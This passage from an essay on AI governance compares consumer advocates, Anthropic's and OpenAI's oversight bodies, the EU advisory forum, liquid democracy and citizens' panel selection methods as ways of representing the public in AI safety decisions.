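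Other customers paid for part of the households' gain. Most advocates have a mandate to represent all consumers, but prices in states with advocates favoured households over factories and shops. Fremeth and colleagues had predicted this because elected politicians appoint the advocates, and households vote. A proxy appointed to speak for "the public" will probably favour whichever part of the public matters to the person who appoints it.

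The evidence is good by the standards of this field, but it isn't experimental. Sixteen of the 33 states had an advocate before the data begin in 1980, so only the other 17 allow a before-and-after comparison. Twelve of those 17 created their office between 1981 and 1984, when much else in the energy business was changing. States also did not adopt advocates at random. Holburn found in *Consumer capture of regulatory institutions* that Democratic governments were more likely to create them when they doubted they would win re-election, apparently to protect their supporters from the next government. Fremeth and colleagues tried to correct for such motives with an instrumental variable, a statistical method for separating an office's effect from the reasons for creating it.

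Their data also show only whether a state had an advocate by law, not whether the access to documents, the right of appeal or the budget made the difference. *Interest Group Representation in Administrative Institutions*, an earlier paper on the same question, links elected commissioners to lower returns as well, so an appointed advocate is not the only way to get this result. Lower returns benefit customers only as long as the utility still invests enough to keep the power on.

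### How far the comparison holds for AI

AI safety has the same basic problem as electricity pricing. The decisions affect everyone, the company knows far more than anyone else, and few people can spend weeks reading the documents. A small office paid to read them seems a sensible solution.

But a consumer advocate depends on a formal hearing. A utility needs permission to raise its prices, the commission has to give reasons for its decision, and a court can review them. No such hearing takes place when OpenAI or Anthropic decides to release a model, so even an advocate with excellent staff would have nowhere to submit evidence. An advocate's office would therefore make most sense as part of a law that requires companies to get approval. Amodei's proposed federal law would create some of the necessary procedure, such as mandatory audits, and adding an advocate with access to the audit files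 and a right of appeal would cost little in comparison.

Consumer advocates know roughly what their clients want, which is lower bills. A public advocate on AI safety would speak both for people who want new medicines soon and for people who would rather wait ten years for them. It could not work out by reasoning alone how much risk these people would accept together. Unless a citizens' panel or a legislature gave it a risk threshold to defend, it would have to rely on its own opinion, which would make it a trustee rather than a delegate.

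Mistakes are also easier to correct in electricity regulation than in AI, where nobody can recall a model once its weights are public. If an advocate pushes electricity prices too low, the utility can ask for another review, and the utilities in the data had one every 3.6 years on average.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Among the AI bodies that might count as standing proxies, four differ a great deal in what they can do.

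| Body | Who chooses its members | What it can see | Formal power | Outside accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Existing trustees, in consultation with Anthropic | Advance notice of some major actions | Elects and removes directors | None that the public can use |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | The OpenAI Foundation's board | OpenAI's safety and security processes | Can halt a release | Two state attorneys general |
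| EU advisory forum | The European Commission | No special access to company files | Advice | Indirect, through the Commission |
| Embedded evaluators | The companies | In principle, what employees see | Findings and advice | None, unless they can publish |

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that requires directors to balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated mission and the interests of people the company affects. The company acknowledges in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that this form does not make directors accountable to anyone other than shareholders. It created the Trust to address this lack of accountability.

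The Trust holds a single special share in Anthropic that carries voting rights but no financial rights. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, which describes the share prospectus, reports that the Trust can elect and remove a majority of the board but cannot dismiss the chief executive directly. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, loops (2026), who read the company's certificate of incorporation in October, reports that Anthropic must also warn the trustees before certain major steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article in German, describes the Trust as able to block important decisions. On loops's reading, the Trust could do this only through the directors it picked.

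The Trust may need the founders' agreement to fill the fourth seat that would give it a majority on Anthropic's seven-seat board. According to Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, the Trust fills three seats alone and other shareholders fill three. The Trust nominates the seventh director, but nobody can appoint or remove that person without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control. Head Topics rewrites other outlets' stories, so this account needs checking against the prospectus. It does fit with a Reuters report in The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* that Anthropic is using an exemption from stock exchange rules to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on that committee.

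The Trust has also been slow to use its power. Anthropic announced that the Trust's appointees became a majority of the board when Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, joined. Another Trust-appointed director resigned in May 2026, and loops found the seat still empty on 7 October. That left three Trust directors and three others. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, whom the Trust is supposed to help oversee, had the deciding vote in a tie.

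In January Anthropic confirmed that the existing trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust choose new ones in consultation with the company. Recent choices include Ben Bernanke, who led the US Federal Reserve during the 2008 financial crisis, and the Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs. Unlike most company directors, the trustees have no financial stake in the company, which is a strength. But members of the public did not choose them and cannot remove them. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explains that the Trust is a "purpose trust", which serves a purpose rather than particular beneficiaries. The beneficiaries of an ordinary trust can complain to a court if the trustees neglect them, but humanity, whose long-term benefit is this Trust's purpose, has no standing to sue.

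*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a critique that predates the share sale, points out that stockholders can apparently overrule, change or abolish the Trust, on terms that Anthropic had not published. A writer using the name loops found no such power in the certificate of incorporation and concluded that it must be in the trust agreement, if it exists, but that agreement was also secret. The agreement is the first thing to look for when judging the Trust, because a proxy will probably be reluctant to oppose shareholders who can abolish it.

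Shareholders now have more money at stake. Anthropic went public on 20 November and expects to keep about $117 billion from the sale of its shares, according to Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, expected the sale to put more pressure on the company's governance. The founders' 50.1% of votes on general matters protects Anthropic from impatient investors, as Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains, but it doesn't protect the public from the founders. Experts quoted in Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* say the company also has wide leeway in deciding how to measure whether it benefits society.

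The Trust is best described as a trustee for Anthropic's mission. It might well protect the public in a crisis, for instance by replacing directors who wanted to release a dangerous model. But the trustees have no duty to find out what the public wants or to explain their decisions to it.

### The OpenAI Foundation

OpenAI's structure gives a proxy more direct power over safety. The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit, appoints and can remove the OpenAI company's directors. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards and halt a model's release. OpenAI accepted these terms in October 2025, when the attorneys general of Delaware and California reviewed its conversion into a public benefit corporation. The company's directors must also consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits, when they decide on safety and security.

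The power to halt releases is much closer to what a public proxy would need than the power to choose directors. But the committee's members come from the OpenAI Foundation's board, which chooses its own successors. When the new structure took effect, everyone on that board except the committee's chairman, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, also sat on the company's board. The Foundation also owned about a quarter of the company, so its charitable budget grows when OpenAI's shares rise. Anthropic's trustees have no comparable conflict of interest.

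OpenAI does better than Anthropic on outside accountability. The two attorneys general are public officials who can enforce the commitments OpenAI made to them. A citizen who thinks the committee has neglected its job can complain to them, though she cannot force them to act. This link to the public is weak, but Anthropic's Trust does not seem to have one.

### The EU's advisory forum

Under Article 67 of the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, the European Commission appoints an advisory forum from industry, small companies, civil society and academia, with a balance between commercial and non-commercial interests. Members serve two-year terms, which the Commission can extend to a maximum of four years. Five public agencies and standards bodies have permanent seats. The forum meets at least twice a year, writes opinions when the Commission or the member states' AI Board asks for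 them, and publishes an annual report.

Article 67 gives the forum no vote, no right to see a company's safety files and no right to go to court. The forum gives civil society groups a seat, but not in the Commission's negotiations with companies, and it lacks almost everything else that tripartism calls for. Companies also sit on the forum, so it cannot speak for the public as a single body. A separate panel of scientists can formally alert the Commission's AI Office that a model may pose a systemic risk, which is a stronger power to raise the alarm than the Act gives civil society groups.

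### Auditors and evaluators

The independent evaluators embedded at Anthropic and OpenAI would see far more than any consumer advocate does if the companies gave them all the promised access. Their findings could be essential to a public proxy, but evaluators are not proxies, because the companies choose them and their job is to find out what a model can do and whether the safeguards work.

Neither California's SB 53 nor the EU's code of practice lets the public choose who evaluates AI models. SB 53 makes large developers disclose how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but does not oblige them to hire any. The EU code, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, calls for outside evaluations of the riskiest models, with exceptions.

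A government could bring evaluators closer to the public without asking them to represent the public. It could assign evaluators to companies, as some schools assign outside examiners, and pay them from a levy on developers. It could also send their reports to a public advocate and the company at the same time. The advocate would argue about what risk is acceptable, so the evaluators could limit themselves to measuring it.

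### Public proxy or expert adviser?

Expertise does not disqualify anyone from being a public proxy, since consumer advocates hire economists and lawyers. These questions help to tell a proxy from an adviser with an impressive title:

1. Whose interests must the members serve under the founding document? A proxy owes a duty to the public or to a named part of it, whereas an adviser owes the client accurate advice.
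2. Who appointed them, and could the organisation they examine have kept a critic out?
3. How do they find out what the public wants? A proxy should be able to point to a panel, a survey or an instruction from elected politicians.
4. Can they get the evidence behind a decision without the decision-maker's permission?
5. What happens when they object? If the decision-maker can go ahead without giving reasons or facing an appeal, they are advisers.
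6. Can they tell the public that they objected?
7. Who could cut their pay after an unwelcome opinion?
8. Who outside the organisation can replace them if they stop doing the job, and could that person find out that they had stopped?

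## Letting people delegate their votes

Members of the public rarely choose the proxies whom a company or government appoints for them. Liquid democracy lets them choose their own, with a different person for each question if they wish. *Liquid Democracy or Direct Democracy?* (Mooers, Campbell and colleagues, 2022) traces the idea to Charles Dodgson, better known as Lewis Carroll, who wrote about it in 1884. Protest parties in Sweden and Germany have used it for internal decisions, and Google tried it among its staff for three years on minor decisions.

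### How votes travel

A country might hold an online ballot on whether AI companies must wait 60 days before using a new model for research on more capable ones. If Ana delegates her vote to her cousin the nurse, who delegates to the security researcher from the earlier example, the researcher's vote has a weight of three. Anyone can take their vote back until the ballot closes. The researcher's weight falls to two if Ana does, and to one if the nurse does, because Ana's vote goes back to the nurse as well. After the ballot closes, the organiser adds up the weights on each side.

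Most writers call the researcher a delegate, but since he may vote as he likes, "vote-holder" is a clearer name.

If the researcher passes his votes to Ana, the three of them form a cycle in which nobody votes because each believes that someone else will. The software has to detect the cycle, and the fairest response is probably to tell all three and ask one of them to vote.

Delegation can also be broad or narrow. LiquidFeedback, the platform that the German Pirate Party adopted in 2010, lets members delegate their votes on everything, on one subject area or on a single issue, as Kling, Kunegis and colleagues (2015) explain in *Voting Behaviour and Power in Online Democracy*. Ana could therefore give the nurse her vote on biological risks and keep the rest.

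### The majority model

The mathematical case for delegation starts from a model that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It assumes that one of two answers is correct, that each voter has the same chance *p* of picking it, and that voters make their mistakes independently. For an odd number of voters *n*, the chance that the majority is right is

P = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over k from (n + 1)/2 to n,

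where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* voters out of *n*. The formula adds up the chances of every result in which more than half the voters are right. If *p* is above 50%, P approaches certainty as the group grows, because individual mistakes increasingly cancel out.

Suppose there are 105 votes, and ordinary voters are right 55% of the time:

| Who votes | Weight of each vote | Chance that each person is right | Chance that the majority is right |
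|---|---|---|---|
| All 105 voters | 1 | 55% | About 85% |
| One vote-holder | 105 | 70% | 70% |
| 15 vote-holders | 7 | 70% | About 95% |

Delegating every vote to one well-informed person makes the group's decisions worse, because nobody can outvote that person's mistakes. Delegation helps when votes go to better-informed people but stay spread out.

The 95% depends on the 15 vote-holders making their mistakes independently. Suppose they all rely on the same safety report, which is sound 80% of the time. Each of them is right 80% of the time when the report is sound and 30% of the time when it is misleading, so on average each is still right 70% of the time. But when the report is misleading, most of them are usually wrong together, so the majority is right only about 81% of the time. More vote-holders would not help, because nearly all the remaining errors come from the report. This is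 a serious problem for AI safety, where most outsiders depend on a few evaluations that the companies allowed. The 105 ordinary voters might also share mistakes if they all follow the same news.

*Liquid democracy under vote correlation* (Gilbert, Schmid and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when people delegate their votes before an audit or a misleading report comes out. It proves that giving votes to people who are better informed on average can leave the group worse off. Suppose several hundred voters are each right 60% of the time whatever the audit says, while many specialists are each right 90% of the time if the audit is accurate and 40% if it is misleading. If both kinds of audit are equally likely, the specialists average 65%, so delegating to them looks sensible. But a majority of the specialists will almost certainly be right after an accurate audit and wrong after a misleading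 one, so the group gets the right answer only about half the time. If the original voters had kept their votes, the group would nearly always have been right.

Gilbert and colleagues' most cautious remedy is to delegate only to people who would do better in both situations. There may be few such people, and the voter has to know who they are. In the model, voters are given this information.

### Questions of value

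How many days a company should wait is a question of value with no correct answer, so nobody can be right about it 70% of the time, and the majority model does not fit. On such a question, a good vote-holder is someone who wants what the voter wants.

AI safety decisions involve both kinds of question. Ana may trust the researcher to estimate how likely an attack is, but he may accept far more risk than she would, and delegating her vote lets him make both judgements for her. An organiser could separate them by asking voters or a citizens' panel to set the risk threshold, and using delegated votes only to decide whether the evidence meets it. But if the delegated question is only about evidence, it may make more sense to ask specialists than to hold a vote.

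For questions of value, a better test is whether delegation produces the result people would have chosen if everybody had voted. *Resilient Liquid Democracy* (2026) applies this test in simulations that use data from a budget vote in the Swiss town of Aarau. When half the voters abstain, a free clothes exchange and a boule project lose their funding. Those projects got 64% of their points from the abstaining half, while the two projects funded instead got only 26% of their points from that half. Delegation could restore some of the absent voters' influence if they choose delegates who share their priorities.

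### What theorists have proved

In *Liquid Democracy*, Kahng, Mackenzie and Procaccia asked whether voters could delegate by a rule that reliably beats direct voting on factual questions. They set two modest conditions: the rule must noticeably improve decisions in at least some large groups, and any harm it does in other groups must approach zero as they grow. They also made the task easier by assuming that people delegate only to acquaintances who are better informed than they are.

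Even so, they proved that no *local* rule can meet both conditions. A rule is local if each voter applies it knowing only who their acquaintances are and which of them are better informed. The simplest failure occurs in a network where everyone knows one central person, who is right 80% of the time, while the others are right two-thirds of the time. If they all delegate to that person, the group is right 80% of the time, whereas if they all vote, its accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows.

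A cleverer rule could tell people not to delegate when they know only one better-informed person. The proof shows why this kind of repair fails:

1. A rule that never makes anyone delegate can't improve on direct voting. So there must be some situation in which the rule makes people delegate, such as knowing three better-informed people out of ten acquaintances.
2. Someone can then design a network in which a huge number of voters are in exactly that situation, and all know the same three people.
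3. The designer adds enough other voters that direct voting would almost certainly succeed, but delegation would fail if the three were all wrong.
4. The chance that all three are wrong stays the same however many voters join.

If each of the three is right 80% of the time, they are all wrong only once in 125 votes. The theorem therefore shows that some harm can persist, but the harm may be small. It also concerns the worst possible network, which may be very different from a real one.

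Kahng and colleagues proved that both conditions can still be met if a central authority limits how many votes anyone can hold, provided nobody is almost always right or almost always wrong. The limit may rise as the electorate grows, but more slowly than the square root of the logarithm of the number of voters, which is below four for a million voters. The result only restricts how fast the limit can grow, so it doesn't give a number to use in practice. But a limit that rises this slowly is much stricter than most organisers would expect to need.

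*In Defense of Fluid Democracy* (Halpern, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) replies that people can also delegate to experts they have heard of but never met, so its model drops the fixed network and lets anyone delegate to anyone. Delegation is then safe in large groups if the largest share of votes held by any one person becomes negligible as the group grows, and if delegation raises the average competence behind the votes by at least a fixed amount.

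They prove that three patterns of behaviour satisfy both:

- Everyone is equally likely to delegate, and those who do always choose someone more competent.
- Less competent people are more likely to delegate, but they choose at random.
- Everyone is equally likely to delegate, and competent people are somewhat more likely to receive votes.

The results hold even though Halpern and colleagues treat everyone in a cycle as voting wrongly. LiquidFeedback just ignores cycles.

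The two papers differ mainly on whether votes will become concentrated among a few people. In Halpern and colleagues' model, competence affects who receives votes but fame does not. But a famous AI researcher might attract votes because thousands of others have already chosen her, even if she isn't the best judge of the question. *Resilient Liquid Democracy* points out that nobody has measured how much holding many votes helps a person attract more.

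### Experiments on delegation

Mooers and colleagues proved a more encouraging theorem for groups of limited size. If a group has known experts and at least two other members, some pattern of delegation always exists that beats having everyone vote and gives no member a reason to change their own behaviour. However, this requires people to delegate sparingly.

The researchers tested this in online sessions with 300 participants, mostly undergraduates, in groups of five with one expert or groups of 15 with three experts. Participants had to work out which of two boxes held a prize. Each received a hint and learned how reliable it was. Experts' hints were 70% reliable, and everyone else's were between 50% and 70% reliable. Non-experts could vote or pass their vote to a randomly chosen expert. In other rounds, they could vote or abstain.

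A group of five does best when non-experts delegate only if their hint is less than about 54% reliable, which happens about a fifth of the time. The group is then right 73.1% of the time, compared with 71.7% if everybody votes and 70% if all the non-experts delegate. Delegation could therefore improve accuracy only slightly, and participants delegated two to three-and-a-half times as often as they should have. They abstained about as often as the theory recommends.

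The voting systems often gave the same answer, and the groups' results did not differ significantly between them. The researchers therefore used the recorded choices to simulate the experiment 100,000 times, and counted only the decisions on which two systems disagreed. In about 70% of the simulations with groups of five, and 67% with groups of 15, voting by everyone was right more often than delegation. Abstention did better than voting by everyone in most simulations.

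People may have delegated too much because the hints came with exact percentages. Someone with a 55% hint who sees that the expert has a 70% hint might hand over their vote, forgetting that others are doing the same. Mooers and colleagues ran a second experiment without such numbers, in which 550 people watched 300 dots on a screen for one second and judged whether some were drifting left or right. The experts were the 20% of each group with the best recent results. On the easier version, they were right only 63% of the time, compared with 58% for the others.

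People again delegated much more often than they abstained. In simulations of this experiment, having everyone vote beat delegation 87% of the time for groups of five, 97% for groups of 15 and 95% for a group of 125.

These results are strong evidence that people misjudge when to delegate on unfamiliar factual tasks. They are weaker evidence about a national ballot, in which people would choose someone they know or admire instead of getting a random expert. In *Liquid Democracy in Practice*, Revel, Halpern and colleagues studied how accurately people decide when they can delegate to a peer. In a related study, *Tracking Truth with Liquid Democracy*, Berinsky, Halpern and colleagues (2021) let groups whose members knew each other delegate votes on general knowledge questions. Mooers and colleagues considered the choice of vote-holders and the spread of votes encouraging, but the study was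 small, and delegation did not produce significantly more correct answers than majority voting.

*Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025), a review of the evidence, suggests that liquid democracy may be worse at finding correct answers than both direct and representative democracy. For factual questions, letting people abstain seems better than letting them delegate, and it is simpler because the organiser doesn't have to track chains of delegation or limit delegates' voting weight. On questions of value, people who abstain can lose out, as in Aarau, where those who stayed away lost projects they wanted. The case for delegation is stronger on such questions, but these experiments did not test it.

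### The German Pirate Party

Kling and colleagues studied the Pirate Party's complete LiquidFeedback records from August 2010 to November 2013. The records cover 13,836 users, 499,009 votes on 6,517 proposals, and 14,964 delegations. Members used the platform to develop the party's programme, so they were voting on real political questions, with no set of correct answers to judge the votes against.

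Most voters held only their own vote, but 38 people held more than 100 delegated votes at some point, and inequality between vote-holders grew over time. One vote-holder, a linguistics professor, became so powerful that his "vote was like a decree", according to the magazine Der Spiegel. After a party congress in 2011, members questioned whether the system was still democratic, and many stopped using it.

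The powerful members seem to have used their votes with restraint. They sided with the majority more often than ordinary users did, and when they could have reversed a result alone, they did so only about a third of the time. When Kling and colleagues removed all delegated votes from the count, 84.9% of results stayed the same.

That figure is reassuring, but it is calculated as if everyone who delegated would otherwise not have voted. Some would have voted, and perhaps disagreed with their vote-holder. Delegated votes also changed about 15% of the results, and the figure doesn't show whether these included the most important decisions.

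In the records, members had also voted the same way as their future delegates 61% of the time, compared with 51% for two random users. This is a small difference for a system that is supposed to represent people's values. Members may have chosen delegates for their knowledge or activity instead. Those who received delegations did vote far more often than the typical user.

Kling and colleagues believe that vote-holders behaved responsibly because their votes were public and supporters could withdraw their delegations at any time. This is plausible, but the platform had no version with secret votes for comparison. The researchers also warn that past restraint doesn't guarantee future restraint. A vote-holder with a stake in an AI company's next release might behave quite differently from a party activist.

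### Online organisations

Decentralised autonomous organisations, or DAOs, are online groups that make decisions through votes recorded on a blockchain. Many let members delegate their votes, and several control billions of dollars, according to Mooers and colleagues. Andrew Hall and Sho Miyazaki studied about 250,000 votes on 1,700 proposals in 18 DAOs. In a16z crypto's *What happens when anyone can be your representative?*, Hall concludes that liquid democracy has potential but needs the right infrastructure, incentives and culture to succeed. That conclusion is notably restrained, given that a16z crypto invests in this industry.

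DAOs show that delegation can work technically on a large scale, with money at stake. But members usually get votes in proportion to the tokens they own, so a rich member can start with more votes than thousands of others combined. A public ballot on AI safety would need to give each person one vote, which requires a secure way to check that each account belongs to a different person.

### Shareholders already vote by proxy

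Shareholders were delegating votes long before DAOs existed. A shareholder who doesn't attend a company's annual meeting can authorise someone else to vote, and most small investors own shares through funds whose managers vote for them. A teacher with a pension may therefore hold a tiny stake in several AI developers without knowing how her fund voted on their safety policies. Some large fund managers now let clients choose between voting policies, but the manager still decides for clients who don't choose.

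Shareholders can use these votes to put AI on a company's agenda. In February 2024, the American trade union federation AFL-CIO asked Apple to report on its use of AI and disclose any ethical guidelines. The proposal failed with about 37% of the votes. Most American shareholder proposals of this kind are advisory, so even a majority could not have forced Apple to publish the report, let alone delay a product.

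Fund managers have the staff to study such proposals, the same advantage that liquid democracy promises. But they owe their clients a financial return, and clients who agree about returns may disagree about risks to everyone else. Many funds also take advice from a few specialist firms. Mooers and colleagues mention research on whether these advisers worsen decisions by giving shareholders less reason to inform themselves. If many managers follow the same adviser, their votes are no longer independent, much like those of the 15 vote-holders who relied on one report.

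At some companies, the founders have enough votes to decide the outcome themselves. Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta through shares that carry ten votes each, and Anthropic's founders hold 50.1% of the votes on general matters. If they oppose a proposal, it fails even if every other shareholder supports it. Published results at such companies also understate how much support these proposals have among other shareholders. If founders with half the votes oppose a proposal and it gets 20% of the total, it has won about 40% of the other votes.

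Shareholder voting lets investors put pressure on a company, but it is a poor substitute for public participation because people without shares have no vote, even though they bear the risks too.

### Safeguards and their costs

**Weight caps**, which limit how many votes one person can cast, are the most direct protection against powerful vote-holders. With 105 votes, a cap of seven guarantees that at least 15 people cast them, but not that those people are well informed. Halpern and colleagues object that a cap requires a central planner to monitor and control delegations. A cap also forces some voters to settle for their second choice when the person they trust has reached the limit. An organisation can get around a cap by recruiting ten vote-holders who all follow its instructions.

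*The Fluid Mechanics of Liquid Democracy* (2018) proposes a gentler method. Each voter names two people they would accept as a delegate, and software chooses between them to keep any one person from holding too many votes. In the paper's mathematical model, the most votes held by one person under ordinary delegation can grow as a power of the number of voters. With two names, it grows very slowly, as the logarithm of the logarithm of that number. No data from real elections were available to test this. Voters also have to trust the software that picks their delegate.

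Another option is *viscous democracy*, which reduces a vote's weight each time someone passes it on. If each step keeps 80% of the weight, the researcher has his own full vote, 0.8 from the nurse and 0.64 from Ana, for a total of 2.44 instead of 3. This discourages long chains, but Ana's vote now counts for less than the vote of someone who had time to vote directly. *Optimizing Viscous Democracy* (2024) notes that earlier work had not examined how to choose the reduction.

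**Expiry dates** end delegations that people have forgotten about. Without one, the researcher could take a job at an AI company and keep voting for Ana for years. But the people most likely to miss a renewal are those who delegated because they had little time, and they would stop being represented without noticing. To avoid this, an organiser can send reminders, or cancel delegations only when a vote-holder changes jobs or declares a new interest. The same rules should apply to AI agents that hold votes. Agents that can vote for individuals already exist, according to RAND's *Enhancing Democracy with AI*.

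**Public voting records** let people see how a vote-holder used their votes, and without them, being able to take a vote back is of little use. But public records give up the secret ballot, which protects voters against bribes and threats. An engineer at OpenAI who holds 200 votes may not dare to vote publicly for a limit on OpenAI's models. Kling and colleagues suspect that publicity also pushed the Pirate Party's vote-holders towards voting yes, because a no from someone with so many votes would visibly sink a proposal.

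A reasonable compromise is to publish the votes of people who hold more than, say, 20 votes and keep everyone else's secret. The rules could also require vote-holders to vote a week before the ballot closes, so that Ana can see the researcher's choice and still cast her own vote. The extra week matters little for a permanent rule on waiting periods but could be too long for an urgent decision about a particular model.

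## Drawing and running a citizens' panel

Organizers choose the members of a citizens' panel by lottery, so nobody can campaign for a seat, and someone who has never thought about AI may serve alongside someone who uses it every day. In liquid democracy, by contrast, each voter chooses a representative, so votes can concentrate on people who are already well known.

*Deliberative Muscles & AI* (Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues, 2026) counts more than 1,000 citizens' panels worldwide. EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, organised one on AI with the University of Geneva in November 2025. Forty residents of French-speaking Switzerland met for four days and wrote proposals. *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (EPFL AI Center, 2026) describes most of the procedure, including some of its weak points.

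### Invitations and volunteers

An organiser needs a list of people to invite, and the choice of list determines who counts as the public. Landemore wants an assembly on frontier AI to represent the diversity of humanity, but there is no list of everyone in the world, so its organisers would have to draw locations first and then people from each one.

In Switzerland the Federal Statistical Office gave the organisers 7,000 random addresses, balanced by sex and by age from 16 upwards. In Germany municipalities hold the population registers, so organisers have to choose which towns to contact and how many letters each should send. *City Sampling for Citizens' Assemblies* (2025) studies this problem with data from a German assembly on nutrition. Contacting fewer towns reduces paperwork but makes the panel depend more on which towns are drawn. French organisers have recruited by random phone calls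 instead. A caller can reassure a hesitant person, but has to accept or refuse people without knowing who will answer next.

Response rates to invitations typically average between 2% and 5%, according to *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens’ assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021). The Swiss letter asked people to fill in a short questionnaire about AI and say whether they would join the assembly. Of the 7,000, 734 filled it in and 177 were willing and free on all four days, an opt-in rate of 2.5%. The organisers blame short deadlines and a technical subject that may have put off people who felt they knew too little about AI.

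Paying members and covering childcare is probably a better use of an organiser's effort than leaving the subject vague in the invitation letter. Payment and childcare remove obstacles that have nothing to do with the subject, though they also make each seat more expensive. A vague letter should attract fewer enthusiasts, but people may reasonably want to know what they are giving up two weekends for.

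The organisers could also use the questionnaire to compare the volunteers with everyone who answered it. Of the volunteers, 49.2% had a university-level education, compared with 44.0% of all respondents, and 6.8% placed themselves clearly on the political right, compared with 11.2%. The organisers have no comparable data on the 6,266 people who never replied.

### The stratified lottery

If volunteers don't resemble the population, a simple draw among them won't either. Suppose an organiser invites 10,000 people and 4% agree, which gives 400 volunteers for 60 seats. People who left school at 16 make up 30% of the population but only 10% of the volunteers. A simple draw would give them about six seats. A stratified lottery reserves 18 for them, their share of the population:

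| | Left school at 16 | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| People invited | 3,000 | 7,000 |
| Volunteers | 40 | 360 |
| Opt-in rate | 1.3% | 5.1% |
| Seats | 18 | 42 |
| A volunteer's chance of a seat | 45% | About 12% |
| An invited person's chance of a seat | 0.6% | 0.6% |

The 45% makes sense, even though it looks unfair to the other volunteers, because early school leavers volunteer about a quarter as often. The lottery makes up for this by choosing those who do volunteer about four times as often. As the last row shows, both groups have the same average chance of being chosen, counted from when the letters go out.

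That average doesn't show how volunteers differ from the people who didn't respond. The 40 early school leavers who volunteered may be unusually curious about technology, and giving them 18 seats does nothing to represent the 2,960 who threw the letter away. Equality by Lot's *Putting the practice of sortition on firmer foundations* (2021), a post on a blog about selection by lot, also argues that the pool of volunteers is usually very unrepresentative and that quotas only "supposedly" compensate. This criticism is fair, since a quota can correct only the traits the organiser has measured.

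People's existing opinion of AI is the obvious trait to add when selecting a panel on AI safety. The organisers of the Korean panel on the Shin-Gori reactors matched members to the population by their opinion of the reactors. The Swiss organisers asked about attitudes to AI (37% of respondents were positive and 31% negative), but composed the group by canton, age, sex, education and political position.

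They also used targets instead of strict quotas. They weighted each volunteer's chance of selection to bring the group close to all the targets at once, and drew replacements for people who dropped out. This worked reasonably well. The share of members with a university-level education fell to 37.5%, and the share on the political right rose slightly to 8.1%, or three of the 37 who stated a position. But eight of the 40 members came from the small canton of Jura and only three from Neuchâtel. The EPFL AI Center warns that a few refusals can cause such imbalances in a group this small.

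Quotas on single traits can produce a panel with the right number of women and the right number of young people but the wrong number of young women, as *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (2020) points out. Setting a quota for every combination soon becomes impossible, because two sexes, four age groups, three levels of education and five regions make 120 combinations, twice the number of seats.

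### How an algorithm evens out the chances

If a panel has to be balanced on only one trait, an organiser can draw separately from each group. When there are several traits, each person counts towards several quotas at once, and even finding a panel that meets them all is a hard computing problem. Older software added one person at a time, using rules designed to avoid choices that would break a quota later. It usually found a valid panel but didn't take into account each volunteer's chance of being selected.

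Flanigan and colleagues tested software of this kind on data from ten real panels. In one lottery, 1,727 people volunteered for 110 seats, so the average chance of selection was 6.4%, but at least one volunteer had a chance of 0.03% or less. The people with tiny chances tended to have many traits that were common among the volunteers. People like them volunteer more readily, but not by enough to make up for such low chances. The unluckiest volunteer's chance was typically less than a hundredth of the average, and nobody can volunteer 100 times as often as the average person when 2–5% of people already do.

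Their own algorithm, LEXIMIN, considers whole panels instead of adding people one by one:

1. It starts with a few panels that satisfy every quota.
2. It works out how likely each of these panels should be, so that the volunteer with the lowest chance gets as high a chance as possible. It then does the same for the second-lowest chance, and so on.
3. It searches for another valid panel that would make the chances more equal, and repeats the calculation with that panel included.
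4. When no further panel would help, it draws one panel at random, using the probabilities it has calculated.

For example, suppose ten people volunteer for two seats: four women with degrees, four men without, one woman without a degree and one man with one. The quotas require one woman and one man, and one person with a degree and one without. Any of the four women with degrees can sit with any of the four men without, which makes 16 possible panels. The remaining two volunteers can sit only with each other, which makes a seventeenth.

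If all 17 panels are equally likely, those two volunteers each have a 6% chance of being selected, and each of the other eight has a 24% chance. LEXIMIN would raise the probability of the two volunteers' panel to 20% and divide the remaining 80% among the other 16 panels. Everyone would then have a 20% chance, and the quotas would still be met.

Volunteers in real pools can rarely all have an equal chance of selection, but LEXIMIN raised the lowest chance from at most 0.03% to 2.6% in the lottery with 1,727 volunteers. Across the ten panels, the lowest chance under LEXIMIN was between 26% and 65% of the average. Most calculations took less than ten minutes, and the slowest took 67. One of the paper's authors worked for the Sortition Foundation, a British organisation that recruits panels and had used LEXIMIN for more than 40 of them by June 2021.

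LEXIMIN can give everyone an equal chance even when most valid panels can never be drawn. In the example, it could pair each woman who has a degree with one particular man and give each of the four pairs a 20% chance. In *Maximally Random Sortition*, de Azevedo and Gölz (2026) criticise LEXIMIN for relying on so few panels, although Gölz helped to invent it. They propose giving every valid panel the same chance of being drawn, which in the example brings back the 6% chances.

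In tests on real lotteries, their method produced panels with more varied combinations of traits. However, the volunteer least likely to be selected had a 3.4% chance on average, compared with 8.0% under LEXIMIN. A combined version keeps LEXIMIN's individual chances and is otherwise as random as possible. In the example, it would give each of the 16 panels a 5% chance and the remaining one 20%. This version seems to combine the advantages of both methods, but it is slow and finished only 48 of 86 real lotteries within the time limit.

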